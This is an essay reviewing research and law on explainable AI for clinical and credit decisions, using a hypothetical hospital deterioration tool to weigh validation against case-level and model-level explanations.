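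Agreement between expert ratings and data can also be circular. In Digitale and colleagues' study, the clinicians' ratings matched the success rates in the data fairly well (an R² of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect linear match). But those rates depended on when clinicians chose to take children off the ventilator. If clinicians at these units share a habit of waiting too long, their ratings and the data will agree even though both are wrong.

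Some designers edit models so that the explanations sound plausible. Two of the data scientists in Wang, Kale and colleagues' study work under a rule that lenders must give applicants reasons for a refusal. They remove counterintuitive patterns because these are hard to explain on the phone. The resulting explanation is both faithful and plausible, but its plausibility is no longer evidence that the model is sound, because the designers edited the model to make it plausible.

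A designer could test reviewers by turning a few curves upside down. If the reviewers also find good medical reasons for the flipped curves, their approval of the real ones is weak evidence that those are right. The specialist who set the asthma weight to zero also shouldn't be the one to review that choice.

Stan and colleagues recommend testing models in cases where the experts' assumptions are incomplete or inappropriate. Their example is a heart sound classifier whose developers built in the frequencies they expected from physiology. It is not yet known whether closer agreement with such expectations makes the classifier more useful to clinicians. A fair test would include patients whose heart sounds differ from textbook descriptions.

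### Explanations that draw on medical knowledge

Designers can add experts' knowledge to the explanation instead of changing the model. In *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*, Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021) argue that domain experts gain little from seeing which words influenced a language model, and that systems should use guidelines and graphs of medical facts to translate such details into concepts that experts use. In their example, a system concludes from a depressed patient's records that he has insomnia, then applies a clinical guideline for insomnia to make a recommendation. Citing the guideline is a faithful explanation here because the guideline helps to determine the recommendation.

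In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI", in which a language model explains to practitioners why a recommendation makes sense instead of how the algorithm produced it. Where appropriate, the explanations would prioritise plausibility in context over algorithmic detail. The design principles draw on theories of explanation, fieldwork with six nursing staff in German home care, and interviews with six AI experts. They intend the approach to complement existing methods and acknowledge that someone must ensure the explanations remain faithful.

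Without that safeguard, the approach could hide the fault in the hospital tool. A language model with good medical knowledge could justify the first patient's 13% risk by citing his age and the absence of other warning signs. It would be unlikely to suggest that asthma protects him, because medical texts don't say so. The doctor would then see better reasons for the recommendation than the ones it was based on.

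The same knowledge could expose the fault if the screen showed it separately from the breakdown. One line would show that the tool counted asthma in the patient's favour, with an attribution of −0.90. The next would quote and date the hospital's current asthma guideline, under which fast breathing in these patients is a warning sign. A doctor could see the contradiction without knowing how the designers had trained the model.

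## Whether proven overall performance makes case explanations unnecessary

A doctor who sees the asthma attribution next to the hospital's guideline has a reason to doubt the tool, but reading both takes time. Some philosophers and doctors think she shouldn't have to read them. They think designers should test the tool thoroughly and she should then rely on the results, as she does with a drug or a blood test.

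Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable. They found no consensus, and no trend towards one over the six years they covered.

### The argument from validation

The argument that validation is enough has four premises:

1. The operator's aim is to make a correct decision.
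2. Tested performance is the best evidence that a recommendation is correct.
3. The present case belongs to the population on which designers tested the model.
4. An explanation of the case adds no reliable evidence about whether the recommendation is correct.

If all four are true, an operator who knows the test results gains nothing from a case explanation.

Supporters of the argument emphasize different premises. Blackman and Veerapen describe the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first. In the passages they quote, London says that medicine's knowledge of causes is "in its infancy", and that findings from rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories behind them. He argues that any preference for less accurate models "carries risks to patient health and welfare".

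*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) focuses on how case explanations can fail for individual patients. Until suitable methods exist, the paper recommends rigorous validation as "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". It objects to the methods available at the time, so a better method could overcome its objections.

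In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that an algorithm's reliability gives doctors reason to trust its results even if nobody can follow the computation. They call this position computational reliabilism. They also accept that a trustworthy result doesn't settle what a doctor should do, so they would not fully endorse the argument that proven overall performance makes case explanations unnecessary.

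### The comparison with drugs and laboratory tests

Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood because it works, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen quote a paper that gives paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants as further examples. The argument is that proven accuracy should likewise be enough to justify using a model.

The comparison with drugs shows that people can reasonably rely on something they don't fully understand. A convincing theory also can't replace a trial. For example, doctors agreed that beta blockers shouldn't be used for heart failure until trials overturned that consensus. But critics have pointed out several differences between drugs and models.

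Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who says that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows the factors in her own decision. She might decide against it for a patient very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare a patient with a model's training data in the same way. That is true if the designers report the relevant characteristics, including, for example, asthma as well as age and ethnicity.

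Drug trials also tend to stay informative for longer than evaluations of a model. A drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, but a model's accuracy can drop when another hospital in the same city uses it. In Thailand, poor lighting at one hospital produced many images that a model for detecting diabetic eye disease couldn't grade, although it had outperformed specialists during development. Blackman and Veerapen regard this as a fault in the model and its data that an explanation wouldn't fix. They are probably right, but the example still weakens the comparison with drugs, because designers have to keep checking a model under conditions that wouldn't matter in a drug trial.

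Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, prefer a comparison with X-ray machines. Hospitals let only specialists operate these machines, because the operator must understand how they can fail. Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy", since designers can provide both. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often include unrepresentative patients, so designers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. This is a good reason to give explanations to designers, but it doesn't show that a doctor needs one for each patient.

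Laboratory tests are a closer comparison because they also produce a result for one patient. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish two levels of explainability, which correspond to model-level and case-level explanations. Doctors know the chemical reactions behind a laboratory test but can't explain why a particular patient's result came out as it did, so they already act on results with only a model-level explanation.

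Amann, Blasimme and colleagues think a general explanation may be enough for some uses of AI, but that others, depending on the risk, will need an explanation of each prediction (a second-level explanation) to protect patients. Such an explanation might, for example, reveal an unusual pattern of inputs.

The comparison also leaves out how doctors check a suspicious laboratory result. If blood cells burst on the way to the laboratory, they release potassium and the reading comes out too high. The laboratory can flag the damaged sample, and the doctor can send another. Both steps help her judge whether to believe the reading, though neither explains it. Running the hospital tool again on the same record would produce the same number, so she would need other information about the case, such as where each input came from, even if she didn't need an explanation of the output.

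### From an accurate model to a good decision

An accurate model doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests without help. In a study of past calls, the system recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and faster.

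A randomised trial confirmed the system's performance, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share of cardiac arrests than dispatchers who didn't. Those who received the alerts rarely acted adequately on them, although they knew how well the system had performed.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues suggest that dispatchers didn't trust the system, perhaps because it raised many false alarms and didn't show its reasons or level of confidence. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls. Even if a system caught every one and raised a false alarm on only 2% of other calls, about two thirds of its alerts would be false. Dispatchers may therefore have thought it reasonable to ignore some alerts. The trial didn't test alerts with explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped.

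A prediction can also be correct but cover only part of a decision. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (McCradden, Hui and Buchman, 2022) cites an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will stop taking an antidepressant. Clinicians thought it could be very useful, but had other things to consider before prescribing. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues point out that a model designed to maximise survival may not suit a patient who cares more about reducing suffering. A doctor can spot this mismatch from a description of what the model optimises, without an explanation of the individual output.

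### One patient in many groups

The validation argument depends on the present case belonging to the tested population. But every patient belongs to many populations, and the model may have a different error rate in each. Choosing the relevant population is difficult, and philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

Suppose that in a test, the original hospital tool recommended no call for 10,000 patients. The recommendation was wrong for those who deteriorated. The first hospital patient, who is under 75 and has fast breathing, raised lactate and asthma, belongs to all of the following groups.

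| Group with no recommended call | Patients | Deteriorated | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Under 75 | 6,600 | 264 | 4% |
| With asthma | 1,100 | 165 | 15% |
| With asthma and fast breathing | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| With the same four input values | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| With the same four values and on the same ward | 3 | 0 | 0% |

All of these error rates are correct, but they can lead to different decisions. A doctor who relies on the overall rate will think the recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, while an estimate based on the 40 most similar patients would be 30%.

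A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases to learn from. The three patients on the same ward all stayed well, but the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from 0% to about 56%. The test results don't show how narrow the group should be, or whether the ward matters at all. Someone has to decide which differences between patients are relevant, and this takes medical knowledge as well as data.

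Measuring calibration by subgroup would help with groups that designers anticipated. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues warn that some errors will remain even after thorough validation, partly because no training data represent every kind of patient.

A case explanation can help the doctor choose which patient group's record to check. The attribution of −0.90 for asthma gives her a reason to look up the tool's record for patients with asthma, though it doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong. Designers could also have the tool show her that record whenever asthma has a large effect on the score.

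### A guarantee that holds only on average

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's estimates into ranges with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose another hospital model predicts how many days patients will stay, and the designer wants ranges that contain the true length of stay for 90% of them. The designer takes *n* past patients who weren't in the training data and sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error in position

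k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past patients, *k* is 90. If the 90th error is three days, each new patient's range is the prediction plus or minus three days.

This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true length of stay, even if the model is poor. The only condition is that the past patients and the new one are interchangeable, as they would be in a random sample from one population. But the 90% is an average over all patients.

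| New patients | Number | True stay within the range | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| With asthma | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

In this example the method keeps its promise exactly, yet the range is wrong for more than half of the patients with asthma.

The designer can fix this by calculating a separate margin from past patients with asthma, but each group then needs enough patients of its own. With only eight patients, *k* is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, and there is no ninth error to use. The method can then meet its guarantee only with a range with no limits, which gives the doctor no information.

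Dividing patients into smaller and smaller groups eventually leaves groups of one. If the inputs include precise measurements on a continuous scale, no past patient will match the new one exactly. Mathematicians have proved that no method can then guarantee 90% coverage for every individual with ranges narrow enough to be useful, whatever the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. A useful guarantee requires an assumption about that relationship, for example that patients with similar measurements have similar outcomes.

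Doctors can often reasonably assume that a model with proven overall performance will work well for the patient they are treating, and it may work well for nearly every patient. But test data alone can't guarantee that it will work well for a particular patient, and neither can a case explanation.

### What a case explanation can add

McCradden and colleagues report an objection by Ghassemi and colleagues that users can't reliably tell whether an explanation is specific to the patient or reflects how the model works in general. The objection is too strong for simple models like the hospital tool, whose attributions follow exactly from its weights and the patient's values. It is more serious for neural networks, whose explanations are often approximations.

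Even a faithful explanation may be impossible to check. McCradden and colleagues compare two cases. If a model diagnoses a collapsed lung and the explanation highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor will easily spot the error. But if a model predicts a high suicide risk because of "history of suicidality", the doctor has no objective way to confirm that this history matters for the patient's present state.

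Cinà and colleagues reply that much depends on the type of data. A highlighted area of an image doesn't show what the model detected there, but an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning. A clinician may also notice that the model treats a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying. This is the strongest argument for showing attributions to doctors, and the hospital tool's asthma weight is a good example.

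But a sound prediction can come with a strange explanation. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* with simulated patients, so they knew the true causes of the disease, and older age increased the risk of kidney disease. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients and tested it on another 100,000. The model had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, yet SHAP showed that older age lowered the predicted risk.

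Both old age and kidney disease put people in hospital, so younger patients there were more likely to have kidney disease than older patients, who were often there for other reasons. The model had correctly learned this pattern among hospital patients. A doctor who rejected its predictions because age seemed to count in the wrong direction would have rejected good advice. Carriero and colleagues stress that the same can happen with a fully transparent model.

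The hospital tool's asthma weight looked just as wrong, and in that case the predictions were wrong too. Nobody could distinguish these two situations using the explanations alone, but the outcomes of similar patients do distinguish them. This supports the premise about tested performance.

Case explanations can still sometimes add evidence. For example, if the attributions include asthma and the patient has never had it, the doctor has found an error in the record. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues expect explanations to help resolve disagreements between doctors and AI mostly when the model has a systematic bias, and much less when the error is random.

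*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues more broadly that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. Better accuracy wouldn't be enough to refute the premise, however. In most of the experiments described earlier, explanations didn't help people reject wrong recommendations, even when total accuracy rose.

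### Reasons that people are owed

Some supporters of explanations argue that people affected by a decision are entitled to reasons whether or not explanations improve accuracy, because they must be able to contest the decision and someone must answer for it. Blackman and Veerapen trace much of this side of the debate to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed explainability as a fifth principle of medical ethics alongside autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good.

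If a lender's model is right about 98% of applicants, a refused applicant still can't tell from that figure whether he is among the other 2%. If the lender has mistakenly recorded someone else's unpaid debt under his name, he can correct the error only if he learns that the debt counted against him. The loan officer also needs to know the reason for the decision before she can defend or reverse it.

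Blackman and Veerapen object that these arguments often confuse an opaque model with an automatic decision. If a person makes the decision and uses the model as one source of information, the affected person can question that person's reasoning. They add that patients consent to treatment even when doctors can't find the cause of their illness. In their view, informed consent requires knowing the risks and benefits but not the mechanism.

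This answer works if the operator has her own reasons. A doctor who examines the patient, considers the tool's estimate and calls for help can explain why she did so. If she follows a score because she has no time to examine anyone, the score is her only reason and the only thing the patient can challenge. Whether the operator can give her own reasons therefore depends on how she works, not just on whether a human officially makes the decision.

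*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, distinguishes between being justified in believing something and being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma identify a related worry among their critics that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Existing explanations may not meet the need either. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. A list of attributions might tell a patient why his score was low without telling him what he could dispute. An explanation must also be faithful to the model, since a patient given a plausible but false reason will contest the wrong thing.

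### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling and Article 86

European law already gives some people a right to reasons for automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. Another court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do to comply.

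The Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation.

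A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the responsible authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

The legal blog Data Protection Report says the right exists mainly so that people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It notes that the ruling doesn't settle what companies must provide if even their developers don't fully understand a model. It also mentions research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which people who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings made worse judgements on average.

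This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so it doesn't cover most decision support. It can still apply when a human or another company makes the final decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part. The two rights differ as follows.

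| | GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | A person subject to a solely automated decision based on their personal data | A person subject to a decision based on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, except systems for critical infrastructure |
| When it applies | The decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The same, if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
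| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. The main duties for the listed systems haven't taken effect yet, and it isn't clear how far people can rely on Article 86 in the meantime.

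Both rights belong to affected persons, not to operators. A refused loan applicant could use Article 86 even if a loan officer made the decision, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The ward patient probably couldn't. The list includes emergency patient triage, but a ward monitoring tool would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover that category.

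### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that designers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The same parts of an interpretable model explain both how it works in general and how it reached a single recommendation, as the hospital tool's four weights do.

Explaining an opaque model requires a second model. In a paper quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues point out that this second model only approximates the opaque one, which remains the basis for decisions. A person who contests the explanation may therefore be contesting something that had no part in the decision, which can't happen with the hospital tool.

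The main objection is that interpretable models may be less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen argue that this follows from mathematics. If *A* contains all possible models for a task and *E* contains only the explainable ones, then

max performance in E ≤ max performance in A

because every model in *E* is also in *A*. Requiring explainability can never improve the best possible result.

The inequality is correct, but the performance gap it implies could be zero. It also compares the best possible models, whereas designers have to find a good one from limited data. A flexible model can learn chance patterns in its training records that don't recur elsewhere. Restricting the choice to simpler models can prevent this and produce a better model in practice. Blackman and Veerapen reply that designers can control the problem by testing on data held back from training. Such testing helps designers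 notice the problem, but it doesn't ensure that the flexible model will perform better.

The evidence on whether interpretable models can match the accuracy of more complex ones varies by task. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. In the pneumonia study, the additive model was nearly as accurate as neural networks. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, however, say that traditional interpretable methods perform worse than neural networks in many uses. They credit Rudin with exposing the weaknesses of approximate explanations but doubt that all such explanations are worthless.

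Images are the hardest case for Rudin's argument. A simple model could assign a weight to every pixel of an X-ray, but a radiologist would learn little from thousands of weights. Amann, Vetter and colleagues similarly argue that, more generally, a regression or decision tree is readable only while it is small and its inputs are meaningful.

For tables of patient data, a sensible designer would try an interpretable model first and measure how its performance differs from an opaque model's. Suppose the opaque model catches 62 of every 100 deteriorations and the interpretable one catches 60, with equally many false alarms. The interpretable model is the better choice only if reading it lets someone correct faults that would do more harm than missing two more deteriorations in every 100. The asthma weight could easily be such a fault, though a test on patients with asthma might also have revealed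 it.

Rudin's proposal avoids unfaithful explanations, but the model still needs validation, because a doctor can understand one of the model's weights perfectly and misjudge whether it makes the prediction wrong.

### Which premises survive

If a model was tested under conditions like those in which operators use it, the objections do not refute the premise that tested performance is the best evidence of correctness. None of them shows that an explanation can replace outcomes from patients like the present one.

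Operators aim to make correct decisions, but they must also consider things the model doesn't predict. They sometimes owe the affected person reasons, even when the model is accurate.

Validation can't establish that a particular case belongs to the population the model was tested on. Someone has to judge this for each case, using information about the inputs, the operating domain and the model's record in relevant groups.

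A case explanation rarely shows by itself whether a recommendation is right, but it can reveal a wrong input or identify the group whose outcomes the operator should check. The premise that it adds no reliable evidence is therefore too strong. Proven overall performance makes case explanations unnecessary as proof that a recommendation is correct, but they may still be needed for other purposes.

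## Whether operators and designers need different information

The doctor has some use for both general facts about the hospital tool and an explanation of its recommendation for the patient in front of her. Guidance on explanations often assigns these two kinds of information to different people. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward recommends that developers generally have global interpretability, so they can predict when the model will behave badly and correct it, and that end users have local explanations, which they need to understand individual decisions. EASA similarly sets separate objectives for developers and end users.

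Ward allows one exception for developers, who may need some local explanations to deal with edge cases, the unusual inputs that a model is most likely to handle badly. The guidance also lists accident investigation, which is rarely the operator's job, as a use for local explanations. It makes no similar exception for end users and cites no experiment to support the division.

### What pathologists wanted to know first

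For *Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction. Before using the network, they wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "subjective point-of-view".

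They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade tumours severely can allow for that when the colleague's opinion differs from her own. She couldn't do this if she knew only the colleague's reasons for one diagnosis.

This is model-level information, but most of it isn't the kind that Ward recommends for developers. Evaluating a model shows its strengths and limitations, and someone chose its design objective. A pathologist could learn all of this without seeing how the network turns an image into a prediction.

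The hospital could put the equivalent on one page for new doctors. The page would include the facts that the tool treats a missed deterioration as four times as bad as a needless call, that it has no information about how the patient looks, and that 15% of patients with asthma deteriorated after it recommended no call, compared with 5% of all patients. The asthma figures would warn the doctor about the first hospital patient even if she never saw an attribution.

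The interviews show what pathologists wanted, but not whether it improved their diagnoses. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, gave pathologists onboarding materials in a study deployment. They describe how the materials affected the pathologists' strategies, which is evidence of a change in behaviour but not necessarily of fewer errors. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about onboarding. They note that researchers still know little about how to introduce AI and its explanations to people without a technical background.

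### Experiments with both kinds of explanation

A few experiments have given people case-level explanations, model-level explanations or both. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) used software that recommends research papers to computer scientists. Like the hospital tool, the software is a linear model, with a weight for each term that can appear in a paper. The model-level explanation listed the terms with the highest weights. The case-level explanation listed the two to four terms that contributed most to one paper's score.

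In the first of two studies, 15 researchers tried each kind of explanation in turn and another 15 had both together. Those with both felt better able to explain how the recommendations should improve than those with the model-level explanation alone (p = 0.015) or the case-level one alone (p = 0.030). Neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Nine of the 30 participants forgot about the case-level explanations or rarely used them, while one reported not using the model-level explanation. The screen layout may have contributed to this.

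The second study, with 30 more researchers, measured performance. Participants judged the relevance of six recommended papers, three of which were irrelevant. They also had to work out which of three other papers the software would wrongly rank last. The groups did not differ significantly on either task. On one of the two topics, people with both explanations took longer to judge the six papers than people with only one. But that comparison involved just 22 participants, and a follow-up study did not confirm the difference.

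On the topic of misinformation on social media, the software had learned to favour papers about coronavirus, so it ranked papers about other misinformation too low. A reader of the model-level explanation could find "covid" among the highly weighted terms and infer what the software was missing. An explanation of a recommended paper gives little direct information about the papers the software left out. A doctor has the same difficulty if the hospital tool gives an explanation only when it recommends a call.

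Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine choosing an image-recognition system for their company. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a picture that combined individual examples with a map of all the images that marked those the system was uncertain about. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations (p = 0.25) and didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted them. The paper reports more mistrust of the picture, but the p-value of 0.07 is above the paper's own significance threshold of 0.05.

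Of the 85 people who said what they had relied on in the picture, 36 named the number of uncertain images and 29 named the individual examples. Choosing a system counts as a designer's task here because it means approving a model for use. About a third of these people based that choice on single cases, although they were lay participants. Everyone in the picture group saw both the number and the examples, so we can't tell from the study whether one would have been enough.

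*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a third experiment, which tested whether written explanations make charts easier to understand. It showed 128 online participants four case-level and three model-level charts, each with and without a text written by a language model. On a five-point scale, the text raised participants' own ratings of their understanding by 0.36 points for case-level charts and 0.32 for model-level charts. It raised trust by 0.26 points for both. The gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of chart for either understanding (p = 0.80) or trust (p = 0.99).

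This result is easy to overinterpret because Truss and colleagues compared the benefit of adding text, not the usefulness of the charts themselves. They also point out that their test can't establish that the two benefits are equal. Each chart came from a different task, such as predicting heart attacks or demand for rental bikes. Only 75 of the participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, although the main effects were similar when the researchers analysed those 75 alone.

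Users' belief that they understand a model is also an unreliable sign that they do. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik gave 16 people an interface that showed SHAP attributions for individual loan applicants beside the typical attributions for each input. After exploring it for 10 to 15 minutes, 11 participants thought they understood at least which inputs mattered most. When then asked to predict the model's output for six applicants, only six of those 11 did better than random guessing.

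Chromik's interface also warned users when an attribution was very unusual compared with earlier predictions. This is a sensible way to combine the two levels, but it would miss the fault in the hospital tool. The tool gives asthma an attribution of −0.90 for every patient who has it, so the first patient's explanation would not look unusual.

Of these four groups of researchers, only Radensky and colleagues measured how well people recognised bad recommendations, and the recommendations were for research papers, where a mistake does little harm. The experiments therefore give no good reason to withhold model-level information from operators, but they don't show that this information prevents errors.

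### When model-level explanations might help

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, propose that studies of model-level explanations disagree because they used different tasks. The explanations seemed to help when people judged predictions from tables of data, such as the risk that an offender will reoffend, but seemed only to add work when people could read the underlying text and judge for themselves.

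This makes sense because someone who can check an answer against its source doesn't need to know much about how the software usually works. A doctor can't tell from a row of numbers that a patient's risk is 13%, so knowing how the tool generally treats each input may be the next best thing. The research-paper experiment is consistent with this explanation, because participants could judge a paper from its abstract.

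However, the comparison names only four studies, and elsewhere the survey cites one of the supporting studies as finding no effect. The pathologists also fit the pattern poorly, because they could examine the tissue images themselves and still wanted to know the assistant's limitations. Ziadeh and Knoche partly allow for this by recommending that people who work with text or images learn what the software is likely to miss, because tired users may look only at what it highlights.

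The survey also claims that domain experts rely more on model-level explanations because they can often decide from the raw data without help, but the study it cites used crowd workers with no stake or expertise in the task. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for, so there is less evidence about doctors, controllers and loan officers than readers might expect from the number of studies.

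### What designers learn from single cases

The division by role has some support among designers. Radensky and colleagues cite a study by Hohman and colleagues in which data scientists found both kinds of explanation useful for understanding a model. The novices among them preferred case-level explanations, and the experts preferred model-level ones.

Even an expert can miss a fault that affects few cases. Asthma, for example, ranked low among the hospital tool's average attributions. A designer who starts from the first patient can change that patient's asthma entry, run the model again and see the risk rise from 13% to 29%. The designer can then search the whole set of cases for the same pattern to see how common the problem is.

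Investigators also need information about the single case. The formula worked as intended on the mistyped lactate result, so they can explain the 14% only by checking the log of what the tool received.

A third use of single cases begins when an operator rejects a recommendation. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, studied a system at the carmaker BMW that recommends what share of a repair bill the company should pay as goodwill after the warranty has ended. Assessors choose a share between 0% and 100%. Simple rules had settled about half of 688,879 earlier requests, and the other 339,391 needed a human assessor.

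The BMW researchers argue that people can't work out why an assessor disagrees with a model that doesn't explain its decisions. The assessor then can't provide useful feedback, and the company can't find inconsistencies in its assessors' decisions. The researchers propose that the assessor and the model decide independently, and that the assessor see an explanation when the two decisions differ.

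A disagreement between the model and an assessor doesn't show which is right. The model learned from assessors' past decisions, and nobody can observe what would have happened if BMW had paid a different share. A hospital can judge this better because it eventually learns whether a patient deteriorated.

### From an override to a change in the model

Suppose nobody has yet compared the hospital tool's results for patients with and without asthma. The doctor sees the first patient's risk of 13% and the attribution of −0.90 for asthma. She calls the intensive care team anyway and has to select an on-screen reason for overriding the tool.

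| Reason for the override | What the designer checks | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | The original laboratory or patient record | Import the value automatically |
| The doctor knows something the tool doesn't | Whether the same fact appears in other overrides | Add an input |
| The tool counts an input wrongly | Outcomes of other patients with that input | Correct the weight |
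| The patient is outside the operating domain | The population in the validation study | Add a warning |
| Circumstances on the ward, such as a shortage of nurses | Nothing in the model | None |

She chooses the third reason and writes "asthma". Without the attribution, she could have reported only that she disagreed or that the patient looked ill, and the designer would have had much less information.

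One override is weak evidence, since people often reject correct advice. The designer therefore looks at the last 1,000 patients for whom the tool recommended no call. Of these, 110 had asthma, and doctors overrode the recommendation for 22 of them (20%). They overrode it for 45 of the other 890 (5%). A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap shows that doctors distrust the tool's advice on asthma, but not that they are right. The 22 patients can't settle this, because the intensive care team may be the reason a patient stayed well after the call. The designer has to look at the 88 patients with asthma for whom doctors followed the tool. Its predictions imply about four deteriorations among them, but there were 13. If doctors called the team for the sickest patients, the remaining 88 should have been healthier than average, which would make the excess more worrying.

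The designer consults the lung specialist, and they agree on the constraint described earlier, that the model must not let asthma lower the predicted risk. The new version will recommend calling the intensive care team for about 13 more patients in every 1,000, including the first patient, so the team should know about the change in advance. The designer tests the new version on recent ward patients, not on the old training records.

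After the release, the designer tells the doctors what changed and keeps counting how often they override the advice. If the doctors still override it for 20% of patients with asthma, either something else is wrong or they haven't heard about the correction.

This process depends on operators noticing faults. In the example, doctors followed the tool for 80% of the patients with asthma. In a hospital where doctors rarely question the tool, the fault might never appear in the override records. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is sound, and designers still need to check the outcomes of recommendations that nobody challenged.

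### What three groups at BMW valued

The BMW researchers also surveyed the people who work with the goodwill system, dividing them into three groups. Model consumers are the assessors, and model builders are IT specialists. Model breakers, such as business specialists, auditors and managers, check that the model serves the company's aims. Builders and breakers both count as designers here, although the breakers are experts in the business rather than in machine learning.

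The first survey had 36 respondents: 16 consumers, 12 builders and eight breakers. They rated the usefulness of attributions and rules, both for single cases and for the whole model, and of typical past cases and counterfactuals. The median answer in every group was at least "agree" for all of these. Only attributions for single cases stood out. The median answer on their usefulness was "strongly agree" among builders and breakers and "agree" among consumers, a statistically significant difference.

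Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues found that all the groups seemed to prefer looking at specific cases and drawing conclusions from them. Under York's division, the assessors should have been the most interested in case-level explanations, and the researchers had also expected the breakers to care more about the model as a whole. An auditor may find it easier to judge whether BMW should have paid 40% of one bill than whether the model gives mileage the right average importance.

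The ratings warrant some caution. Respondents called all of the explanations useful, so the researchers suspect that many didn't fully understand how they differed. BMW also funded the study and employed two of its authors.

A second survey of 23 people compared four ways of presenting attributions for a single decision. Respondents preferred a text that listed the main reasons for and against a payment. All groups agreed that the explanations increased their trust and would help them work faster, but the survey didn't measure whether they made better decisions. The researchers warn that greater trust can lead to over-reliance, and suggest monitoring whether assessors begin to accept or reject nearly everything.

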